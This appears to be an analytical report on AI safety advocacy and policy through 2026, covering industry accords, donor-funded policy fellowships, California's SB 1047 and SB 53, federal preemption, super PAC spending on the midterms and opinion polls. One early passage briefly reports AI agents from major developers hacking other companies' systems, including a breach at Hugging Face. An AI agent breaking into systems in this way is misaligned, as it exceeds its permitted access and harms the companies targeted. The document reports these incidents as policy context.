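The accord's documented author is a chief executive who was worried about regulation, but safety groups may have contributed to it indirectly, since they had recommended outside audits for years. A company that drafts its own rules will choose practices it already follows, and some developers had adopted these practices under pressure from safety groups or because they employed people with similar views. This influence is plausible, but nobody has traced it.

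AI Central also complained that the accord had no deadlines, but the signatories have since agreed to some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These are still promises to the White House, with no legal penalty for breaking them.

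### Did officials listen to advocates or react to incidents?

Official interest in AI safety fell between the Bletchley and Paris summits, then rose sharply in 2026. Advocates were working throughout, and there were more of them in 2025 than in 2023, so their efforts can't explain the timing of these shifts very well.

The AI hacking incidents of summer 2026 explain it better. Mint's *Trump gets Big Tech to sign AI safety pledge* describes the accord as coming after incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly hacked other companies' systems. Baker Botts says some federal agencies increased their pressure after a wave of such breaches, most notably the one at Hugging Face. The FTC opened an investigation into several developers. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, which will report on the risks and opportunities within 120 days.

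The change in attitude began before the Hugging Face attack. Trump had held off signing one AI order because, Gizmodo reports, he did not want to hinder America's lead over China. But in June 2026 he ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes this as an apparent reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks. The models' growing ability to hack probably got officials' attention first, and the July attack made the danger harder to dismiss.

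CeSIA also thinks that Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, and a dispute involving the US Department of War did more to alert officials than any open letter so far. Its view is fairly persuasive because it initiated one such letter itself, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It adds that officials now worry about hacking but not yet about engineered pandemics or loss of control. If so, incidents may draw attention only to the kind of danger they demonstrate, and advocates still have to make the case for the others.

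Advocates also affect what officials learn from an incident. METR audited several of the 2026 incidents, and AI Central reports that the FTC plans to seek testimony from METR as well as from the companies. METR could explain what had gone wrong because it had spent years learning how to test models. But it didn't control the remedy, which Zuckerberg was able to draft within days.

### How policy fellowships work

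A policy fellowship pays someone with technical knowledge to work in a government office or think tank that might not otherwise be able to hire them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known one in American AI policy. The fellowship grew out of a programme that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, funded with a $2,869,940 grant titled *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*.

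1. Candidates apply, with no need for policy experience. The current call, which Rutgers University reproduces, is open to everyone from new graduates to senior professionals.
2. Successful candidates take ten weeks of part-time remote training and receive mentoring.
3. Horizon helps them find a host, such as a Senate office, a congressional committee, a federal department or a think tank. The host can turn them down.
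4. They work there full time, usually for one or two years according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, while Horizon covers the salary.
5. Afterwards they look for a permanent job, sometimes with the same host.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets US agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, and long-standing fellowships, such as those of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, place scientists in Congress.

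Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, says that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. This is a good result for a training programme, but it doesn't show whether the fellows changed policy. People who apply to such a fellowship already want to work in government, and some would have done so without it.

Horizon no longer depends on a single donor. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this, or 39 per cent. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage money for donors whose names need not appear in the filings. The figures therefore don't show how many independent donors support the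 programme.

### The criticism of donor-funded fellows

In October 2023, a Politico investigation found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity in the offices of the three senators who were leading on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Another fellow had come directly from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI companies. Others worked in the Pentagon, the State Department and two congressional committees important for AI rules.

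Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called this a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not draft laws or brief legislators on subjects where their backers stood to gain. Former congressman David Skaggs asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a supposedly independent foundation. Other critics worried more about the agenda. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would distract legislators from bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy.

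Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. Senators' spokespeople said the senators made their own decisions, and one fellow, who worked mainly on biotechnology, had limited involvement in AI policy.

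The denial about screening is only partly convincing. An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also said candidates need not hold any particular worldview. Even without strict screening, people who worry about AI catastrophe are more likely to hear about such a fellowship and apply.

Horizon listed its fellows on its website, where Politico found some of its information, so Fortune's (2023) claim that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence is too strong. But a legislator advised by an aide may not know who ultimately pays the aide, so Skaggs's demand for full disclosure seems reasonable even if every fellow is scrupulous.

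The article showed that the fellows had access, and Open Philanthropy's own description of the work included drafting legislation. But the article did not identify a clause that a fellow had written or a senator whose mind a fellow had changed, and Blumenthal's licensing plan did not become law. Both critics and supporters had reasons to assume that the placements gave fellows significant influence.

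The controversy started earlier and continues. Winters (2022) described in *Playing Both Sides* how the charity of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny brought Ben Buchanan into the White House from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded with Open Philanthropy's money. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university.

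Buchanan helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later defended. This is a clearer case of influence than any of the congressional fellowships because he had a senior role in a specific policy. It is less clear whether his former employer's donor influenced that policy. Buchanan says he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and the Examiner accepts that his ties to CSET don't prove that its donors dictated his views.

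### Do safety rules favour large companies?

A more serious charge is that safety groups help the largest developers, whether or not they intend to. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so licences would entrench those companies.

The personal and financial links between Open Philanthropy and the developers supported her argument. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its officials, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president.

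Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the grant to OpenAI was for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from his investment in Anthropic. The Examiner reported that in 2025 he transferred the stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity. This removes most of his personal financial motive, though the charity would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well.

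Levine also denied that the rules would help large developers. He argued that rules for the most advanced models impose costs on companies with vast resources but not on start-ups that build less dangerous systems.

Whether Raji or Levine is right depends on how a rule is designed. Suppose a licence costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 10 per cent of revenue for a start-up that earns $50 million, but only 0.05 per cent for a company that earns $10 billion, so Raji's objection holds. If the rule exempts models trained with computing power below a certain threshold, the start-up pays nothing and Levine has the better argument. But a start-up that grows past the threshold would face the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders.

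The companies' behaviour doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had links to the same funder but disagreed about licensing. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to require licences, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking winners".

AI Central applies the charge to the 2026 accord. The accord says its measures may later be worth writing into law. If that happened, the signatories would have written rules that they already met and smaller rivals did not. This could happen, but a voluntary agreement doesn't bind anyone who hasn't signed it. For now, the signatories' more obvious benefit is avoiding stricter rules for themselves, which safety groups would also object to.

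### A French centre's private memos

CeSIA says that outsiders don't see about 70 per cent of its work, which is mostly memos and letters for a single policymaker. Its website exists largely to establish its credentials. Staff who began by delivering urgent warnings in meetings now try to find out what an official is working on that month, then send a short note about it or introduce the official to someone useful. The subject may have little to do with catastrophic risks, but weeks or months later the official may call with a question about them.

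In many of the notes, CeSIA tells an official that a measure is politically safe, for example because another official document already contains the same wording. It also makes this case with a poll it commissioned, which found that French people favoured red lines for AI by about nine to one. When the G7 countries were preparing a list of questions for AI companies to answer publicly, CeSIA says it secured questions about whistleblowers and about the point at which a severe risk becomes unacceptable.

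CeSIA concentrates on the few people in the French executive who deal with AI. It thinks two or three well-briefed advisers are worth more than many members of parliament, since the EU has already passed the main law and a French president has great power over the rest. ControlAI has good reasons to brief many MPs in Britain instead, because prime ministers come from Parliament and its members can put pressure on them. CeSIA's method is riskier in some ways, because an adviser may leave after the next election and a bad meeting with one of three important people does more harm than a bad meeting with one of 650 MPs.

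CeSIA argues that the AI safety community undervalues work inside governments because funders and colleagues notice research, press coverage and public statements instead. This bias is probably real, since nobody gets public credit for a confidential memo. But the same secrecy hides memos that officials ignored or that gave bad advice, so it is hard to tell whether the work is undervalued. Another person who works on AI policy in France doubts that CeSIA caused some of the successes it has associated itself with, and worries that nobody corrects poor inside work because nobody sees it. CeSIA has since clarified that it was not in most of the meetings where the larger decisions it lists were made.

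A few of CeSIA's claims could be checked, at least in principle. It says it contributed particular amendments to the G7 questions and a section of a UNESCO draft on red lines. It could show dated memos in confidence to an independent reviewer, who would compare them with successive official drafts. This would be far more informative than listing important decisions and noting that someone must have worked on them out of public view.

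CeSIA measures its success partly by how often official documents cite its recommendations. ControlAI's Gabriel Alfour has raised a problem with this measure, which would remain even if a document's wording matched a recommendation exactly. Officials mostly adopt language they already find acceptable, so an organisation that pursues citations may gradually learn to recommend what governments were going to do anyway. CeSIA takes this objection seriously, and says an adviser must at some point state the risks plainly or become a sycophant.

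### Proposals for governments with other priorities

Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, recommends proposals that reduce AI risk and "genuinely" serve something else the government wants, so that progress doesn't depend on first convincing it that AI catastrophe is likely. A ministry that cares about growth might fund AI tools for developing vaccines, which would also help against an engineered pandemic. One that cares about national security might pay for experts to track what new models can do. Almost any government should want a plan for responding to an AI-assisted attack on its power grid.

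She warns against pretending that a safety measure serves another purpose when it doesn't. A simple check is whether the proposal would still be worth adopting if AI posed no risk of catastrophe. The power-grid plan easily passes this test, but a ban on superintelligence would be much less likely to, so this approach can't deliver what ControlAI or PauseAI most want.

The British institute replaced "safety" in its name with "security", a subject that better suited a government that wanted growth and good relations with Washington. It kept its staff and much of its work. But a body that survives by serving a government's other aims can lose the parts of its work that only its original supporters cared about. CeSIA's work for the G7 carries a similar risk, because a government that wants to be seen acting can be satisfied when companies answer questions publicly, even if the companies become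 no more careful.

Whittlestone therefore wants advocates to keep making the case for safety directly. She also wants them to draft regulation that no government would accept today, because an incident could suddenly make it acceptable, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict. When such an opportunity arose in September 2026, Zuckerberg's draft was the one that reached the president.

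## AI safety groups in state legislatures and elections

Some AI safety groups sponsored state bills that the largest AI companies openly opposed. By 2026, supporters and opponents of such laws were each spending tens of millions of dollars on American elections.

### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. Both chambers of the California legislature passed it comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written.

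| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Official sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode AI), Economic Security Project Action | Encode AI, Secure AI Project, Economic Security Action California |
| Developers with the main duties | Those whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train | Those whose models took more than 10^26 operations, if they earn over $500 million a year |
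| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, or 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

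SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for preventing serious harm. For example, the attorney general could have sued a company for releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties. SB 53 instead lets each company write its own safety rules and penalises it for hiding or breaking them. For a model that cost $200 million in computing, the penalty for a first violation could have been $20 million under SB 1047, but is at most $1 million under SB 53.

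Wiener had weakened SB 1047 before the final votes. He dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. These changes won cautious support from Anthropic, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

In his veto message, Newsom said SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. This can't have been his whole reason, since SB 53, which he signed in 2025, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53's lighter duties and the weaker opposition to it probably mattered more. By 2025 the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so SB 53 required little new of them. Anthropic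 endorsed it, and the other large companies opposed it much less than they had opposed SB 1047.

SB 53 was also politically easier for Newsom to sign because it was based on his own experts' advice. When he vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he would consult a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had criticised the bill. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener revised SB 53 to match. Newsom might never have asked for that advice without SB 1047, so the sponsors of the failed bill deserve some credit for the later law. But they gave up a lot to get it, including the outside audits that Wiener removed from an earlier version of SB 53.

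### New York and the laws of 2026

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, went through a similar process. The version passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, on condition that legislators rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The revised law keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Baumgartner and Jones would expect such copying after a first success, though New York copied California's compromise rather than its more ambitious bill.

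The record in other states is mixed. Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had asked him to veto it. In Colorado, xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the state's 2024 AI Act in court, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law that relies mainly on notifying people. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements. No court had ruled on the lawsuits when Colorado replaced its law, so a state may retreat from a law even if opponents never prove it invalid.

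In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that would have required safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to reintroduce it next session.

### How a coalition saved state laws in 2025

Congress can undo safety groups' work in state legislatures by preempting state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium.

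The moratorium had many opponents because it threatened many kinds of law. Musicians stood to lose protection against voice cloning, parents' groups wanted rules for chatbots, and state attorneys general, including many Republicans, wanted to keep their powers. AI safety groups joined them, but governors and attorneys general probably had more influence on Republican senators.

The vote overstates senators' opposition to the moratorium, because even Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. The decisive moment came the day before, when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, abandoned a five-year compromise she had negotiated with him. Child-safety advocates and populist conservatives had attacked the compromise, and her state is home to much of the country-music industry. A group worried only about losing control of AI would have had much less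 to offer her.

### Where preemption stands now

President Trump then tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the government considers "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. Broadband Breakfast reported that Congress had still not passed a preemption law by late November.

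The main bill in Congress has become much less threatening to the states. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) records a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the act would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

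SB 53 and the RAISE Act both deal with transparency and incident reporting. The bill would also stop California from adding the audits that Wiener removed. It would not affect state laws that protect children, govern companies that use AI, or apply to businesses in general. Many members of the 2025 coalition would therefore lose little if it passed, and safety groups could have little help defending their own laws.

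On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws stronger than the federal one and override weaker ones. For example, if the federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a state could still require a report within 24 hours but could not allow 15 days. Ordinary preemption could override both state deadlines. Under floor preemption, however, someone would have to decide which laws count as stronger, and companies would still face different rules in different states.

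Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may have to go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will have 56 senators in the new Congress, so a bill that needs 60 votes will require at least four Republicans. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans.

### Leicht's objection to the coalition

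In *The Flood*, the AI policy writer Leicht argues that the alliance against preemption is good at blocking laws but ill-suited to passing them. The alliance includes unions, child-safety groups and right-wing populists, and he thinks most of them would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on AI safety. Safety groups that depend on these allies can't easily accept such a trade either.

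Leicht's example is the June draft, which he says would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI, made them easier to enforce and given the government's AI testing centre more money. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety group with links to Public First, responded with advertisements against Trahan that left out the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht worries that other politicians will now avoid proposing compromises on AI safety.

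He liked the draft but concedes that it almost certainly would not have passed. He also recognises that safety groups had a reason to refuse it, since they believed growing public concern would bring them better terms if they waited. So far they seem to have been right, since five months later Trahan was offering to let stronger state laws survive. But the better terms may be why she lost the bill's Republican author. If a much worse AI incident happens before a federal law passes, refusing the June draft will look like a mistake.

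### The two networks

Both sides of this dispute prepared for the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support candidates who want light regulation and a single set of national rules. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* reports from federal filings that the group had received about $125.8 million by 29 October 2026. Over 99 per cent of this came from five donors. Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each.

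Leading the Future's organisers copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million to defeat the industry's critics and help its allies in both parties, usually with advertisements about something other than cryptocurrency. Leading the Future also ran advertisements about subjects other than AI. In Texas, its advertisements called a candidate a "MAGA warrior" who would lower families' costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*.

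Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, run Public First, which supports candidates who want stricter safeguards. Carson told Bloomberg that Leading the Future was "the forcing function" for creating the group. Scripps News reports that Public First's nonprofit arm had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave another $1 million.

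Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, says Anthropic gave the nonprofit money on the condition that it not be spent on elections. Such a condition only partly limits election spending, because if a company pays for a group's lobbying and staff, the group can spend more of its other donations on candidates.

### Reconciling the totals

Press reports give very different amounts for what the networks spent, because they count different things.

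| | Leading the Future | Supporters of stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the midterms, from Bloomberg | At least $54 million | Over $63 million (Public First's own figure) |
| Federal filings to 20 October, primaries | About $26 million | $32.1 million (several groups) |
| Federal filings to 20 October, general election | About $8 million | $6.9 million (several groups) |

The filings cover independent expenditures, which are mostly advertisements for or against a named federal candidate. CNBC added them up, and UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports CNBC's figures. The figures exclude spending on races for state office, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million. They also exclude general advertising about AI and data centres, on which Leading the Future's affiliate Build American AI spent over $5 million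 in three states.

Leading the Future may have spent well over $54 million. Its network had $34 million left at its last report before the election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). It had taken in almost $126 million, so it had apparently paid out about $90 million. Some of the spending is hard to trace because the network paid more than $30 million to newly created Delaware companies. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained that this hides the consultants and advertisers who ultimately received the money. The network has said its methods are legal, and the Federal Election Commission did not have enough members to rule on the complaint.

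Public First's $63 million total is even harder to check. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries. If about $27 million of that came from Leading the Future, Public First spent roughly $23 million. It had added only $1.1 million in the general election by 26 October. The rest presumably includes late spending, general advertising and transfers to other committees, such as the $3 million it gave to one that supported Wiener's campaign for Congress. Comparing one side's filings with the other side's own total will therefore give a badly wrong picture of their relative spending.

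### The Bores primary

The two networks spent over 40 per cent of their primary money on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who had helped write the RAISE Act, ran for the open seat and became Leading the Future's first major target.

Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, had spent $1.1 million against Bores by February. The attacks were mostly about immigration. Bores had worked for Palantir, a data company that had contracts with the federal immigration police, and text messages urged voters to reject his "hypocrisy". Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its immigration work, and that Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, had co-founded the company. He told Bloomberg that the AI industry's open hostility to him had been "nothing but a benefit so far".

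Anthropic's employees gave Bores's campaign $168,500, and one of its researchers put $50,000 into a super PAC that supported him. Public First's Democratic committee eventually spent about $15 million for Bores, while Think Big spent just over $8 million against him. In June he lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, with 35 per cent of the vote to Lasher's 39.

Under the simple contest formula, Bores's side had a 65 per cent chance of winning, because it supplied $15 million of the $23 million. One defeat does not refute the formula, but the formula ignores every factor except money. Leicht says Lasher was the favourite from the start. If so, Public First's money may have turned a certain defeat into a close one, or neither side's money may have had any effect.

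It is also unclear what Leading the Future gained. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, so the industry spent $8 million to replace one supporter of regulation with another. The main purpose was probably to warn other politicians. Leicht thinks this partly worked, because congressional leaders have encouraged members to say nothing about AI. He also partly blames Public First for this silence, because when two rich networks fight over a seat, any candidate who talks about AI seems risky.

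The race also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million, three times what the network had spent against Bores. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again, according to NDTV Profit. Bores said the spending had helped make AI a political issue. That is probably true, though defeated candidates tend to look for something positive in a loss.

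### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future had a much higher win rate than Public First. As of early November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it had backed had won (85 per cent), compared with ten of Public First's 17 (59 per cent).

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at that point. CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* reports that its candidate in one of them, Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith, has since lost. Depending on the other race, the group's candidates will have won 41 or 42 of 48 races. Aaron Flint, a Republican it supported in a close race in Montana, also lost.

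Most of this success came from picking safe seats. A network that backed 40 candidates with a 98 per cent chance each and eight in even races would expect about 43 winners, or 90 per cent, even if its spending changed no votes. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) calls this the "back the winners" strategy, in which a group gives modest sums to near-certain winners to earn their goodwill and improve its record. In 2024, Fairshake backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000, also 85 per cent.

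White's *Election results* looked at spending by AI and cryptocurrency groups in the primaries for 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91 per cent), but only 72 per cent of the money was spent on the winning side, because they won less often in the races where they spent more.

In the general election, results depended mostly on the candidate's party. Democrats won at least 259 House seats, took control of the Senate and won in states that Trump had carried easily. Leading the Future's largest general-election spending was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on her, though Bloomberg put the figure at just over $4.1 million. Party affiliation also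 hurt Republicans backed by Public First. The group spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a primary in Alabama, in a district redrawn to favour his party, but he then lost to the Democrat.

Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But donors with no particular interest in AI policy did just as badly. The main Republican super PAC for Senate races spent over $558 million, and all the candidates in its top five races lost, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Republicans were already facing anger about living costs and a war in Iran. AI, particularly data centres, was an issue in many campaigns, but Graham's defeat is weak evidence that voters punished her for her AI donors.

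Close primaries are a better place to look for an effect, because party matters less and voters know less about the candidates. Public First spent over $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly survived a primary challenge in North Carolina. That money may well have decided the race. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so Public First kept an informed ally. But there is no obvious reason to think her progressive opponent, Nida Allam, would have voted for weaker AI rules.

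A candidate's victory may not help the donor. Leading the Future spent $2 million in Florida on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and publicly supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

### Did the money give safety advocates leverage?

Supporters of the spending can argue that it stopped Leading the Future from becoming another Fairshake. In February 2026, Doug Calidas of ARI said that Democrats and Republicans were scared of a repeat. By November, a legislator who wanted to regulate AI could expect someone to spend money supporting her too. The industry's main target had lost by only four points, and Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, both authors of well-known state laws, had won seats in Congress. Public First spent $600,000 against Rutinel's Republican opponent. This protection would be valuable even if the money elected nobody, because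 politicians act on their fears.

The sceptical explanation is that voters did this without Public First's help. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said members would be "much more frightened" of voters than of spending by the AI industry. Trahan's new offer on preemption came 16 days after an election that gave her party control of both chambers, which was reason enough for her to want to concede less to Republicans. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, but they might have done so anyway after a year of AI incidents.

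The money probably gave safety advocates some leverage in the spring, when politicians still feared the industry's super PAC and public anger had not yet shown up in election results. Its added effect by November is much harder to see. New members' votes in 2027 will be better evidence, especially if some support a safety bill that their party's leaders dislike.

### Did it make them partisan?

Public First tried hard to avoid favoring either party, with a leader and a super PAC for each. In Florida's 25th district, its Republican super PAC spent almost $1.6 million on the primary to help Scott Singer, who later lost to a Democrat supported by Leading the Future. Public First also backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

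The effect may still be partisan. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* notes that several of the Republicans Public First supported lost, while the Democrats it supported did better. Its best-known allies in the new Congress are therefore Democrats, and incoming Democratic committee chairs are the allies most likely to pass the laws it wants. A Republican who sees this has less reason to accept its help next time. Leicht thinks existing safety groups already put off some politicians, such as pro-technology moderates who would accept a narrow set of rules for the most advanced models.

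This evidence suggests that the elections made safety advocates more dependent on Democrats, though not by choice. That is a problem because Democrats need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature to pass laws. Public First's unsuccessful support for Republicans may therefore have been more sensible than its record suggests. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan laws, including on the safety of advanced models, but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

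### Did it tie them to Anthropic?

Newspapers routinely call Public First "Anthropic-backed", and White treats it as one of the factions funded by the AI industry. Suspicion that safety rules serve one company can then spread to other safety groups, even those that have never taken money from Anthropic.

Public First's defenders can fairly point out that its opponents had more than $125 million from people with a direct financial interest in light regulation, and that no other donor was offering $40 million to oppose them. The rules it wants would also apply to Anthropic. Leading the Future depends on far fewer donors, and nobody expects a candidate to refuse its help because it comes from companies that dislike regulation.

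It is difficult to tell whether Anthropic's money has influenced what Public First asks for. Public First opposes preemption of strong state laws, but Anthropic opposed preemption before it gave the money, so their agreement proves nothing either way.

Safety groups that want to fight elections without this problem have at least one model in Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that describes itself as a group of workers and activists. It launched in June and spent more than $1 million against two candidates, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Flint in Montana, who both lost. Its budget is tiny by comparison, however. The next large source of money is likely to be employees of AI developers rather than the companies themselves. Leicht expects many of these employees to become rich when their employers go public, and to spend some of the proceeds on AI policy. Public First could then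 rely less on gifts from Anthropic, but more on people whose wealth depends on Anthropic's share price.

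## Opinion surveys and studies of protest

Super PACs depend on rich donors, but a public campaign mostly needs people. In polls, large majorities agree with much of what AI safety organisations say. Before 2023 these organisations made little use of that support because they worked mostly through experts and officials. Whether a small expert community should now seek a mass following depends partly on how much those majorities matter to politicians and on how protest affects the groups that don't take part.

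### What people say they want

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults that the polling centre AP-NORC ran in late September 2026. In it, 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, and Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on this. They differed more on speed, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans saying AI was developing too quickly.

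CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from the same month. Respondents generally wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. It is hard to do both, so a legislator can claim public support for voting either way.

British surveys have found similar views. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, surveyed about 3,500 people in late 2024, and 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The figure in its previous survey was 62 per cent, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. This is a mild question, since someone can find a law reassuring without wanting to campaign for it. ControlAI commissioned a more direct question from YouGov in January 2025, and 60 per cent of British adults said they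 would outlaw AI that is smarter than humans.

Several American polls have asked about a pause, which is PauseAI's goal. They include the survey company Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, and a CNBC poll reported by UA.News.

| Poll | Sample | Proposal | In favour |
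|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
| CNBC, 2026 | Registered voters | Companies pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules | 52% |

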